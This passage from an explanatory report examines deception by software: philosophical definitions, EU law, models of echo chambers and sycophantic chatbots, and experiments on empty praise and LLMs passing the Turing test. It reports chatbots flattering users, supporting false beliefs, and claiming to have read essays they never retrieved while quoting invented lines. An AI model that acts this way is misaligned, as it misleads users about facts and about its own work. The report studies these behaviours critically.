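The figures are invented, but if the essay is bad, any increase is a move away from the truth. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) offers an account of where her assumption comes from. On this account, a signal gets its meaning in settings where sender and receiver want the same thing, as teachers and students mostly do, and keeps that meaning in settings where they don't. The random program gains nothing from the student's error, so it misleads her but doesn't deceive her unless somebody benefits from the error.

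Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, applied this approach to AI. They say a system behaves deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The system need not aim to produce those beliefs, as long as they are systematically related to an outcome involved in its training or functioning. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) also sets mental states aside and defines deception by a signal, a mistaken receiver and a benefit to the system.

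*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives a practical reason for such definitions. A definition that requires an intention to trick people will miss manipulation that emerges unintended from a system's automated behaviour, which may be the larger threat. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), however, accepts that Park's definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood. A language model may repeat a popular misconception because its training made the false sentence likely. Someone misled by it can't distinguish this from a calculated lie, but an engineer needs to tell them apart to prevent the next falsehood.

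### Whoever built it

Bonard retells one of Grice's examples, in which a man called Ludo leaves a woman's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will think she did it. Ludo is the deceiver, and the handkerchief, which has no beliefs or intentions, is the object he uses to deceive. A program without a mind could be a deceptive object in the same way.

Weizenbaum took this view of other people's programs before he wrote ELIZA. In 1962 he published a short article called "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", about a simple strategy for the board game gomoku. In its opening, which Shrager reprints, Weizenbaum writes that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". He proposed measuring the program's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by how long they stay fooled.

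The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related charge against robot pets in 2002, arguing that owners benefit from them as companions only by deluding themselves about what the pets are, and that manufacturers act wrongly when they encourage or count on the delusion. In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale describes a milder, everyday form that he calls "banal deception". Few people believe that a voice assistant with a human name and a stock of jokes is human, but its designers draw on the way people normally respond to a voice, and users play along because it makes the device easier or more pleasant to use.

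Weizenbaum set out to conceal ELIZA's lack of understanding. But he also published the whole script and did his best to dispel the illusion, which people who intend to deceive don't usually do.

In the 1962 article, Weizenbaum joked that the programs with the highest IQs are those so complex that the author himself loses track. One of his examples, learning programs, shows a weakness in blaming the author. If a chatbot learns flattery from users' ratings, perhaps none of its makers set out to fool anyone, and carelessness seems a fairer charge than deceit. They can become responsible later if their company discovers the flattery and chooses to keep it because flattered customers renew.

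Users disagree about who is to blame for a chatbot's manipulative tactics. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define these tactics to include both designed and emergent ones, and showed examples to 34 people. Participants variously blamed the company and its developers, the model, or users, and often thought responsibility was shared or unclear.

### The user's share, and Tarsney's test

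Users can contribute to an illusion that somebody else arranged, as victims of deception always do. A detective draws his own conclusion from a planted handkerchief, and a male firefly flies on his own to a predator that imitates a mate's signal. Weizenbaum held that the insight people found in ELIZA was their own contribution, which could suggest that only the user is to blame and that "I am sorry" is like a face in a cloud. But no one shapes a cloud because people see faces in it, whereas Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because patients would assume that its empty replies had a purpose.

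*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines deception by its effect on the user, regardless of what happens inside the system. A statement is deceptive if it leads the people it addresses away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and time to think). It is manipulative if it does the same to their choices. By this definition, the chatbot's praise for the bad business plan was deceptive if the plan's owner would give up his high opinion of it after an afternoon with the market figures.

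Tarsney wants this definition to support stricter standards for AI-generated content than people normally apply to one another. It is attractive for that purpose because no one has to prove what a model intended. However, somebody must work out what a person would believe under conditions that may never arise. The definition also does not require any benefit, so an honest error could count as deception, depending on how much information those conditions include.

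| Where the deception lies | ELIZA's "I am sorry" | Random praise | Click-counting recommender | Chatbot trained for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the program's intention (traditional definition, Ward) | No | No | No | Only if it has intentions, a disputed point |
| In regular misleading that pays (Skyrms) | Yes, if the reply stays in use because it misleads | No, unless somebody gains by it | Only if the site gains when readers take the page for a fair sample | Yes, if ratings reward the falsehood |
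| With the designer or operator | Partly: Weizenbaum built the illusion, then explained it | Yes, if the maker passes the praise off as a judgement | Only if the operator encourages the mistake | Yes, once the company knows and leaves it in |
| With the user | Mostly | Largely | Largely | Partly, though the chatbot states the falsehood outright |
| In the distance from considered belief (Tarsney) | Yes, if the belief would not survive a reading of the script | Yes, for a bad essay | Unclear, since a ranking is not a statement | Yes |

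The recommender is the least open to the charge of deception because it shows the reader nothing false. A reader who understands that the page follows her clicks can end up with a very narrow page and no mistaken belief about it. Software can therefore narrow what people see without deceiving them, and each charge needs its own argument.

### Mannequins and scarecrows

Critics of effect-based definitions of deception argue that they are too broad. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes the broadest kind, which counts any case where an AI system's outputs are false or lead to false beliefs. Outside computing, the same standard would count a shop mannequin as deceptive if a hurried customer mistook it for an employee.

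The narrower definitions avoid this result because the shop profits from the mannequin showing off a coat, not from the customer's mistake. *Deception as Mimicry* draws the same line in biology, where a resemblance counts as mimicry only if it serves certain purposes. A harmless snake with a coral snake's rings qualifies because the rings keep predators away. Likewise, a scarecrow protects the field only while the crows take it for a man. A rough test is whether the object would still do its job if everybody knew what it was, as the mannequin would and the scarecrow would not.

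By this test, whether a program deceives can depend on how people use it. ELIZA would fail as an imitation human once users knew the truth, but it might still work as a prompt for talking about one's family. The click counter would work as before. The chatbot's praise might still be pleasant to read, but the business owner would have no reason to treat it as advice.

A deeper objection is that the firefly gets a meal, whereas a program has no interests that anything could benefit. Defenders can reply that benefit matters only because it explains why the misleading signal persists. Among animals, the benefit may go to the sender's genes instead of the sender, as Fallis and Lewis acknowledge. This reply works, but a person normally decides whether a simple program's hand-written sentence stays in use, so the deceivers are the same people under the effect-based view as under the designer view.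 The effect-based view adds a deceiver mainly when training has selected the misleading reply without anyone deciding on it.

### Users who know better

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months. According to a passage from his 1976 book that Bonard quotes, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with the program. Weizenbaum concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. He probably concluded this too quickly, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. Her request suggests that she had something personal to type, but it does not establish that she believed anything false. On the traditional definition, deceiving someone, unlike lying to them, requires actually causing a false belief, so if she had none, she was not deceived.

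People who know they are using a machine can still be wrong about what it has done. Stone and Stojnić discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays and gave it links to them. It told her it was reading "every word", but it had not retrieved the essays, and she caught it quoting lines she had never written. She knew she was using a chatbot, so a label saying so would not have helped. The Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025) separates deception through misleading content from the mistaken belief that a system is a friend or therapist. A label identifying the system as a machine mostly addresses that mistaken belief.

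Skyrms and Barrett argue that a signal should stop carrying information if the receiver can see that the sender's interests oppose his own. A wary buyer, for example, learns nothing from a used-car dealer's opening claim. Deception becomes possible when the receiver can't see this conflict, as with the male firefly. Many real cases fall in between. Fallis and Lewis point out that deception should be possible in poker even though every player expects it, and that a big bet may create just enough doubt to make an opponent fold. Similarly, someone who knows that chatbots flatter may discount their praise but still give it some weight when it deserves none.

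### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies only to software that fits its definition of an AI system. Article 3 defines such a system as one that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The preamble excludes programs that only carry out operations under rules defined entirely by people. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission also excluded basic data processing, classical heuristics and very simple predictions, such as a past average. It included some hand-written programs, such as older expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge.

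ELIZA only matches patterns and substitutes words, so it probably falls outside the definition, along with the random praiser and a list of most-clicked stories. The trained chatbot meets the definition. A filter that recommends films by counting shared likes is a borderline case, because recommendations are one of the outputs the definition names, but the filter produces them with arithmetic that a person wrote.

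Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. Starace and colleagues summarise it as a prohibition on deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the technique's objective or its effect, and it also covers harm that is only reasonably likely. While the Act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed defining deception as an intentional act by the AI system. The final text contains no such definition, and because it includes effects, regulators need not prove that anyone intended the distortion. However, it describes the techniques as "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", which seems to reintroduce intention. The Commission softens this in its guidelines on the ban, where it accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques that no person intended.

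Under the two articles together, a hand-written script that pressured lonely people into ruinous purchases would probably escape the ban, while a trained chatbot that printed the same sentences could fall under it. Other European law closes part of the gap. The Digital Services Act of 2022 defines a recommender system as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information, a definition that includes a click counter. All but the smallest platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders and may not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Very large platforms must also offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be processed fairly and transparently, whether the program is simple or advanced.

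The rule that fits ELIZA most closely is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under it, a trader's practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them into a transaction they would not otherwise have made, even if every statement in it is correct. The directive also takes account of groups who are especially vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. A company that sold a keyword program as a friend who cares would be responsible for that claim, even though the program has no beliefs.

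## Mathematical models of how an echo chamber forms

A program that ranks a page by clicks keeps applying the same rule to its own results, and the effect of this repetition determines how narrow the page gets. We can use a mathematical model to work out how narrow that will be, but only if we assume a reader much simpler than any real one.

### A feed that counts clicks

The example below is this report's own, with invented numbers. A feed shows two kinds of item, A and B. After each round the program counts the clicks, and each kind's share of the clicks becomes its share of the next feed. If A's current share is *s*, and the reader clicks on an A item with probability *p* and on a B item with probability *q*, then on average

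next share of A = *s*·*p* / (*s*·*p* + (1 − *s*)·*q*).

Suppose the feed starts with equal numbers of A and B items, and the reader clicks on 55 per cent of the A items and 45 per cent of the B items. A gets 55 per cent of the clicks in the first round, so it gets 55 per cent of the next feed, which fairly reflects her taste. She now has more A items to click on, so A's share of the clicks rises to about 60 per cent, although her taste has not changed. A has about 73 per cent of the feed after 5 rounds, 88 per cent after 10 and 98 per cent after 20.

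Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by *p*/*q*, here 11/9, and nothing in the model reverses this growth. A weaker preference only delays the result. With click rates of 51 and 49 per cent, A needs about 100 rounds to reach 98 per cent.

The rule divides one number by another, with no goal and no model of the reader. It treats her clicks as if she had chosen from an even selection, when the previous round had already made the selection uneven. If the engineer divided the clicks on each kind by the number of times the feed had shown it, A's share would go to 55 per cent and stay there.

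A fixed minimum share for B also stops the drift. If at least 20 per cent of the feed must be B, A reaches 80 per cent in the seventh round and stays there. Another approach fills one-fifth of the feed at random, half with A and half with B, and the rest according to clicks. This guarantees B only 10 per cent of the places, but A settles at about 67 per cent, because clicks on the random B items increase B's share in the next round.

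*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyses such loops more generally, allowing the user's interests to change as well. It found that a recommender that predicts interests perfectly often drives them to an extreme quickly. Better prediction can therefore speed up the narrowing, although the click counter also causes narrowing without predicting anything. The best remedies the paper found were continuous random exploration and a pool of candidate items that keeps growing.

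### Biased readers and three recommenders

Whether a narrow feed or a circle of like-minded friends makes people's opinions more extreme depends on how they respond to what they hear. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) starts from a standard model by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1 that gives their support for one side of a question. At every step, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their friends' opinions.

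Suppose two groups of equal size hold opinions of 0.7 and 0.3, and everyone has three friends in their own group for each friend in the other. If everyone adopts the average of their friends' opinions at each step, members of the first group move to 0.6, the average of three 0.7s and one 0.3, and then to 0.55. In this model, *homophily*, the tendency to associate with similar people, slows the groups' convergence but doesn't reverse it.

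Dandekar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure disagreement as the sum of the squared differences of opinion between each pair of friends, weighted by the strength of the tie. Averaging never increases this total, however homophilous the network is. They acknowledge that two hostile camps with few ties between them score low on this measure, because it counts only disagreements between friends. If the sum covers every pair of people instead, DeGroot's averaging can increase it for some choices of weights.

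To get opinions to move apart, they add *biased assimilation*, in which people accept evidence that fits their view and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. In a well-known experiment from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found that people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence. In the model, a person with opinion *x* multiplies the support they hear for one side by *x*^*b* and the support for the other by (1 − *x*)^*b*, where *b* is the strength of the bias. If *m* is their friends' average opinion, and they again go entirely by their friends apart from this bias, then

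next opinion = *x*^*b*·*m* / (*x*^*b*·*m* + (1 − *x*)^*b*·(1 − *m*)).

When the bias *b* is 0, the model is plain averaging. When *b* is 1, the group that started at 0.7 moves to 0.78, then 0.86, and eventually to 1, while the other group moves to 0. If *b* is at least 1, this happens at any degree of homophily. For weaker biases, the result depends on *h*, the ratio of same-group to other-group friends. The groups reach consensus if *b* is below 2/(*h* + 1) and settle into lasting disagreement if *b* is between that value and 1. With three same-group friends for every other-group friend, the threshold is 0.5.

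Setting *b* = 1 also turns this equation into the one for the click-counting feed, once the feed's current mix replaces the opinion and the click rates replace *m* and 1 − *m*. The program weights new clicks by what it has already shown, just as a biased person weights new evidence by what they already believe.

Dandekar and colleagues then consider three simple recommenders, which suggest books based on which readers own them. Every book is red or blue, but the recommenders do not use the colours. An unbiased reader is equally likely to accept either colour. A biased reader whose collection is 60 per cent red accepts a red book with probability 0.6 and a blue one with probability 0.4. A recommender polarises a reader if her majority colour makes up a larger share of the books she accepts than of her collection.

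All three algorithms rely on random walks between readers and books. SimpleSALSA goes from the reader to one of her books, then to one of that book's owners, then to one of that owner's books, which it recommends. SimpleICF picks one of the reader's books at random and recommends the book most closely linked to it through shared owners. SimplePPR repeats SimpleSALSA's walk many times and recommends the book it reaches most often.

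The figures below come from the model's formulas for a reader whose collection is 60 per cent red. They assume a very large catalogue and readers whose tastes are spread evenly from all red to all blue.

| Recommender | Red share of accepted books, unbiased reader | Red share of accepted books, biased reader |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 53% | 63% |
| SimpleICF | 60% | 69% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |

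SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF polarise only biased readers, whereas SimplePPR polarises everybody. This is because when most of a reader's books are red, each red book is slightly more likely to be where a walk ends, and picking the single most frequent book makes a red recommendation certain. The collaborative filter worked by hand earlier has much the same weakness, because it scores each book by counting the same three-step paths from the reader, and a page with one free place shows only the top-scoring book.

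In this model, the choice between recommending a likely book and recommending the most likely one determines whether an unbiased reader keeps a mixed collection.

### Separation with no ranking

People can also sort themselves, as the economist Thomas Schelling demonstrated with coins on a sheet of paper. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) is chiefly about racial segregation in the United States, but its two groups could be any two that people can tell apart. The simplest version of the model is a random line of 35 stars and 35 zeros. If fewer than half of a symbol's eight nearest neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest place where at least half are.

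At the start, 26 of the 70 were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves, all 70 were content, but the line had separated into six solid blocks, and about 81 per cent of neighbours were alike. A line of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone. Schelling got similar results on a board of 13 by 16 squares, where like neighbours rose from about half to about 80 per cent. Each move changes both the old neighbourhood and the new one, which can make others want to move.

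Schelling's result is often exaggerated. When he required only about a third of a counter's neighbours to be like it, he found slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. He also left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and conceded that individual choice might deserve only third place among the causes. A researcher's notebook, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how American segregation came about.

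Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, applies the idea to online groups instead of streets. He randomly assigns 100 users, each with one of two fixed opinions, to 20 groups. At each step, one user meets ten others from the same group and leaves for a random group if too few of them agree. No program ranks or filters anything, yet users separate almost completely by opinion once they want slightly more than a tenth of the people they meet to agree with them.

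The threshold is sharp because users leave far more often when they demand slightly more agreement. In an evenly mixed group, the chance that none of ten people agrees with the user is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that at most one agrees is 11 in 1,024. Törnberg's simulation ran for 100,000 steps, or about 1,000 turns per user, so the higher demand raises departures from about one per user to about eleven, and each departure shrinks the remaining minority. Groups also average only five people, so many are lopsided by chance from the start. The paper's title overstates the case, since users who leave for lack of agreement do have a weak homophily preference.

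Törnberg reaches the surprising conclusion that filtering might help keep a group mixed. A program that showed people more of the group's like-minded members might keep them from leaving. He doesn't expect the same cascade of departures on networks such as X, where unfollowing somebody changes one's own feed but gives other people no new reason to leave.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) found that a follower network also became sorted by party when language models ran the users. They simulated 500 users, each with a character sketch based on an American election survey, who could post, repost and follow. After 10,000 steps, the network's average E–I index was −0.84. This index is the number of ties across parties minus the number within them, divided by all ties, so about 92 per cent of ties were within a party. Two other language models produced the same general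 pattern.

The paper says this happened without recommendation algorithms, which isn't quite right. Half of each user's timeline came from accounts they followed, but the other half was strangers' posts that had been reposted many times. A variant that showed the strangers' posts in chronological order provides better evidence. It spread attention much more evenly, cutting the Gini coefficient for followers (0 for perfect equality, 1 for complete concentration) from 0.83 to 0.51, but it did not reduce partisan sorting, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Showing users more posts from the other party also made little difference to the sorting. Of six changes the researchers tried, only favouring empathetic and reasoned posts reduced it, and then only to −0.74, which means about 87 per cent of ties were still within the same party.

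The simulated users are probably too partisan, however. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) compared networks generated by a language model with published measurements. On one measure of polarisation, two ways of prompting the model gave scores of 0.52 and 0.64, while follower ties on Twitter had scored between 0.33 and 0.42. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) checked generated networks against what Americans said about the people around them. Even networks with a plausible overall shape put too many Democrats or too many Republicans around particular social groups. Larooij and Törnberg's 92 per cent therefore depends on how these simulated users behave, and some of that behaviour may come from the language model's training text.

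These simulations make it harder to blame an algorithm just because an echo chamber exists. Schelling warned against inferring people's motives from the patterns they produce, and the same caution applies to inferring what a ranking program did. A sorted network might result from ranking, from people's choices about whom to follow, or from users leaving groups where they feel outnumbered. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes some models in which individual biases produce echo chambers without any technology, and others in which algorithms amplify them.

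People can sort themselves into groups, but that does not show that the algorithm plays no part. The click counter narrowed a feed to 98 per cent A for someone with no friends. Larooij and Törnberg also mainly measured who follows whom, and ranking could narrow what people see without changing that. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 agents and found that moving verified news up the feed increased engagement with it more than adding news or attaching a celebrity's name did. The researchers compared only the effect of adding news with an experiment on people, and the effect was in the same direction in both.

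The kind of ranking matters too. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) compares recommenders that match users by opinion with recommenders that use the structure of the network, and concludes that matching by opinion creates homophily by design. It also finds that allowing users to repost greatly changes the outcome. Reposting is central to Larooij and Törnberg's explanation as well, since people discover new accounts through posts that the people they follow choose to repost. Even a platform without ranking is therefore shaped by its engineers' decision to include a repost button.

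### A single machine that supplies all the echoes

A chatbot can reinforce a person's beliefs as an echo chamber does, without a crowd. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly according to probability theory. She starts out considering both answers equally likely, and each round of the conversation has four steps.

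1. She voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60 per cent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot obtains two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the false one.
3. With probability π it answers sycophantically, by reporting whatever would best support the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
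4. She updates her beliefs, taking the report for an honest random pick.

Each report multiplies her odds for the answer it supports by 1.5. The paper calls a spiral "catastrophic" when she becomes 99 per cent sure of the false answer, which takes 12 more reports for that answer than for the true one. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, became significantly more common at π = 0.1, and happened in half of all conversations at π = 1.

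The chatbot in this model only supports her latest remark, without trying to convince her of anything. But its support makes her more likely to repeat the remark, much as the clicks on A items put more of them in the feed. To check that invented evidence alone did not explain the spirals, the researchers also tried a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of her opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every level above zero.

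Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false reduces the problem but does not remove it. With the paper's numbers, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the false answer in 64 per cent of rounds. A truthful flatterer can therefore report such a piece in 64 per cent of the rounds in which the user voices the false view, whereas an impartial chatbot would do so in 40 per cent. If the chatbot always flatters, these probabilities imply that once the user is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, most of what she hears supports it, although every report is true. In the simulations, truthful chatbots produce fewer spirals, but the rate still rises with π.

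The ideal user calculates correctly but trusts a chatbot she shouldn't, so Chandra and colleagues also model a user who has been warned. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its reports, but not how often it does so (π), which she estimates as she goes. The warning greatly reduces spirals, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 they remain significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5 the rate falls because constant flattery is easy to spot, so she learns to ignore it and her belief stays near even odds.

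Even when the warned user has a truthful chatbot, spirals are more common than with an impartial one if π is 0.2 or higher. Flattering her with selected facts is more effective than flattering her with invented ones, and the researchers suspect this is because selected facts are harder to detect statistically. They compare this to a result in economics in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

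A user with a correct picture of the chatbot's possible behaviour is still vulnerable, but a standard theorem of probability limits how often she can become nearly certain of a falsehood. If she starts at even odds, she will reach 99 per cent certainty in a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the increases as small, but point out that even a tiny rate would affect many people among a billion users. The theorem's limit does not apply to the unwarned user, because her picture of the chatbot is wrong.

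Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a related result with a different model. Their chatbot generates examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user has stated, and the user treats these examples as new evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many users, the chatbot's reply does not change the probability of each hypothesis. However, each user grows more confident in the hypothesis she started with, so users who started with different hypotheses become surer of different things.

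They tested this on 557 people who had to guess the rule behind sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. About 30 per cent found it when the chatbot showed random even numbers, compared with 6 per cent with an unmodified chatbot. But people shown examples chosen to confirm their guess were not significantly less likely to find the rule than people shown examples chosen to contradict it (8 and 14 per cent), so the experiment only partly supports the model.

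### Tastes, menus and outside sources

The click-counting feed reached 98 per cent because the reader's taste never changed. Suppose instead that she gets bored, and her click rate for A falls by 2 percentage points, while her rate for B rises by 2, for every 10 points that A gains in the feed. The two rates are equal when A has 75 per cent of the feed, and the drift stops there. If seeing more of A made her like it more, the drift would speed up. It is difficult to tell which is closer to the truth because, as *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* acknowledges, researchers cannot observe a user's interests directly and have to infer them from something like clicks.

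The feed model and Dandekar and colleagues' recommenders also assume that readers can get only what the program offers them. Someone who gets half her news from a feed that is 98 per cent A and half from an evenly mixed newspaper sees 74 per cent A overall. The Reuters Institute's review notes that people do use several sources, so measurements contradict this assumption fairly clearly. Törnberg also cites field research in which partisan habits persisted after a platform reduced its amplification of political content. In the click-counting model, by contrast, returning to an even feed would immediately lower A's share of a reader's clicks to 55 per cent.

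Outside sources make a similar difference to the chatbot user. If she also hears one impartial fact per round from someone else, such as a nurse, the tipping point with a truthful chatbot that always flatters moves from about 71 per cent to about 92 per cent. With two such facts per round there is no tipping point, and the evidence leans towards the truth whatever she believes. This calculation assumes she gives the nurse's facts as much weight as the chatbot's. The original model better describes a person who has stopped talking to other people, or who discounts what they say, as biased assimilation would predict.

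Real people also seem to make less use of warnings than the ideal user does. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,800 people on chats about personal disputes. The labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. The ideal user works out from the conversation how far to discount each reply, but a person who reads that a chatbot tends to flatter may well agree and still think it is right about their quarrel. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a warning about a different danger did reduce influence. Telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them cut the average shift in their attitudes from about 13 points to about 6.

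## Laboratory tests of simulated empathy, flattery and passing for human

In a mathematical model, equations determine how users react to a machine's words. To find out how real people react, researchers have to run experiments. Weizenbaum sketched some in 1966 but never carried them out. Other researchers later ran similar ones, in which they told people that their conversation partner was a computer or a person, and compared Weizenbaum's program, ELIZA, with much better ones.

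These experiments measure whether people like a machine's reply, feel that it understood them, or wrongly believe that a human wrote it. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but any of them can happen without the others. For example, people enjoy compliments even when they know a program wrote them, and a judge may decide that a curt, unhelpful conversation partner is human.

### Praise and comfort from a script

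Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a guessing game, to which they contributed questions. The computer praised the first group's contributions, and the group believed that the praise reflected the quality of their work. It also praised the second group, who knew that the praise had nothing to do with what they had done. It gave the third group only neutral feedback.

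Compared with the third group, the people who received empty praise felt better, enjoyed the interaction more, thought more highly of the computer and believed they had performed better. Their answers were much like those of the people who thought the praise was sincere.

Their opinion of their own performance is the most surprising result. Like the random praise for essays discussed earlier, this praise carried no information about their work, and they knew it, yet they apparently rated themselves higher anyway. They had no false belief about the machine, but they may have come away with one about themselves. (A questionnaire filled in straight afterwards may also have picked up a good mood.)

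With only about 14 people in each group, the experiment would usually miss a difference of less than about one standard deviation. It is therefore stronger evidence that empty praise beats neutral feedback than that empty and sincere praise work equally well.

In a second experiment, Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people gave more help to a computer that had earlier helped them than to a different computer. They also worked longer, did better work and felt happier. The data also contained signs of retaliation.

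Comfort from a script can affect behaviour too. In 2002 Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Rosalind Picard published an experiment in which people played a computer game designed to frustrate them. For one group, a program then used only text and buttons to ask about their feelings, reflect them back and express sympathy. A second group could complain to the computer but got no sympathy, and for a third the program ignored their feelings. The people who received sympathy chose to keep using the frustrating system significantly longer than either of the other groups. People may give kind answers on a questionnaire out of politeness, but they are less likely to keep using a system for that reason. A company might therefore use a few prepared sentences to keep people using a product that has just annoyed them.

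Timothy Bickmore and Picard tested whether such effects last. In a study published in 2005, they asked 101 people to use an exercise program every day for a month. Some had an animated adviser with scripted small talk and expressions of concern, while others had the same adviser without these features. After four weeks, people still liked, trusted and respected the sociable version more and were keener to continue working with it, so the appeal of scripted warmth was not due to novelty alone.

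Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, challenged the idea that people treat a computer just as they would treat a person, using almost exactly the comparison Weizenbaum had proposed. Everybody held a structured, typed conversation with the same scripted program, but some of them thought they were talking to a person in another room. Those people did many more of the things people do to establish a relationship. Since both groups had the same script, the difference must have come from their beliefs about who they were talking to.

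### ELIZA against the language models

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a way to test that belief. In his imitation game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and each tries to persuade the judge that it is the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games with two groups, undergraduates in San Diego and workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes. The typical game had only eight messages.

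The machine was either ELIZA or one of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Every language model received the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a *persona*, a description of the character to play. The character was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

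The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the study.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
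| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |

The test included ELIZA to check whether the judges were paying attention. If judges pick a machine as the human half the time, the machine may be a perfect imitation, or the judges may be bored and clicking at random. The same pool of judges picked the real human over ELIZA about three times in four, which rules out random clicking. In a much larger test, described in *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model, and they identified the bots correctly only 60 per cent of the time. That test had no weak program for comparison, so, as Jones and Bergen (2023) pointed out in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, nobody can say how many of the errors came from skilful imitation and how many from inattention.

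These percentages can overstate how many judges were fooled. A judge has to choose one of the two witnesses, so someone with no idea will pick the machine half the time. If 46 per cent of ELIZA's judges had guessed and the rest had known the answer, ELIZA would have won 23 per cent of its games without convincing anybody. Guessing alone cannot explain the 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 with a persona. Something in the conversation must have led judges towards the wrong answer in at least 46 per cent of those games (by coincidence, the same number).

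### Why the scores do not rise with sophistication

Judges were about equally good at telling ELIZA and GPT-4o from people, although ELIZA is on the lowest of the five steps of sophistication and GPT-4o is on the highest. GPT-4.5 without a persona probably has a modest advantage over ELIZA, but the difference was not significant in either group. Across both groups, it won 50 of 141 games, while ELIZA won 31 of 133. Giving GPT-4.5 the persona doubled its score.

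People probably identified the two weakest witnesses as machines for different reasons. Some of those who judged ELIZA to be human said it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They had learned to expect helpful, talkative assistants, and ELIZA, a 1960s program, dodged every question. A language model has the opposite problem, because its answers can show too much knowledge. Verdicts based on a witness not knowing something that any AI would know were among the most accurate in the study.

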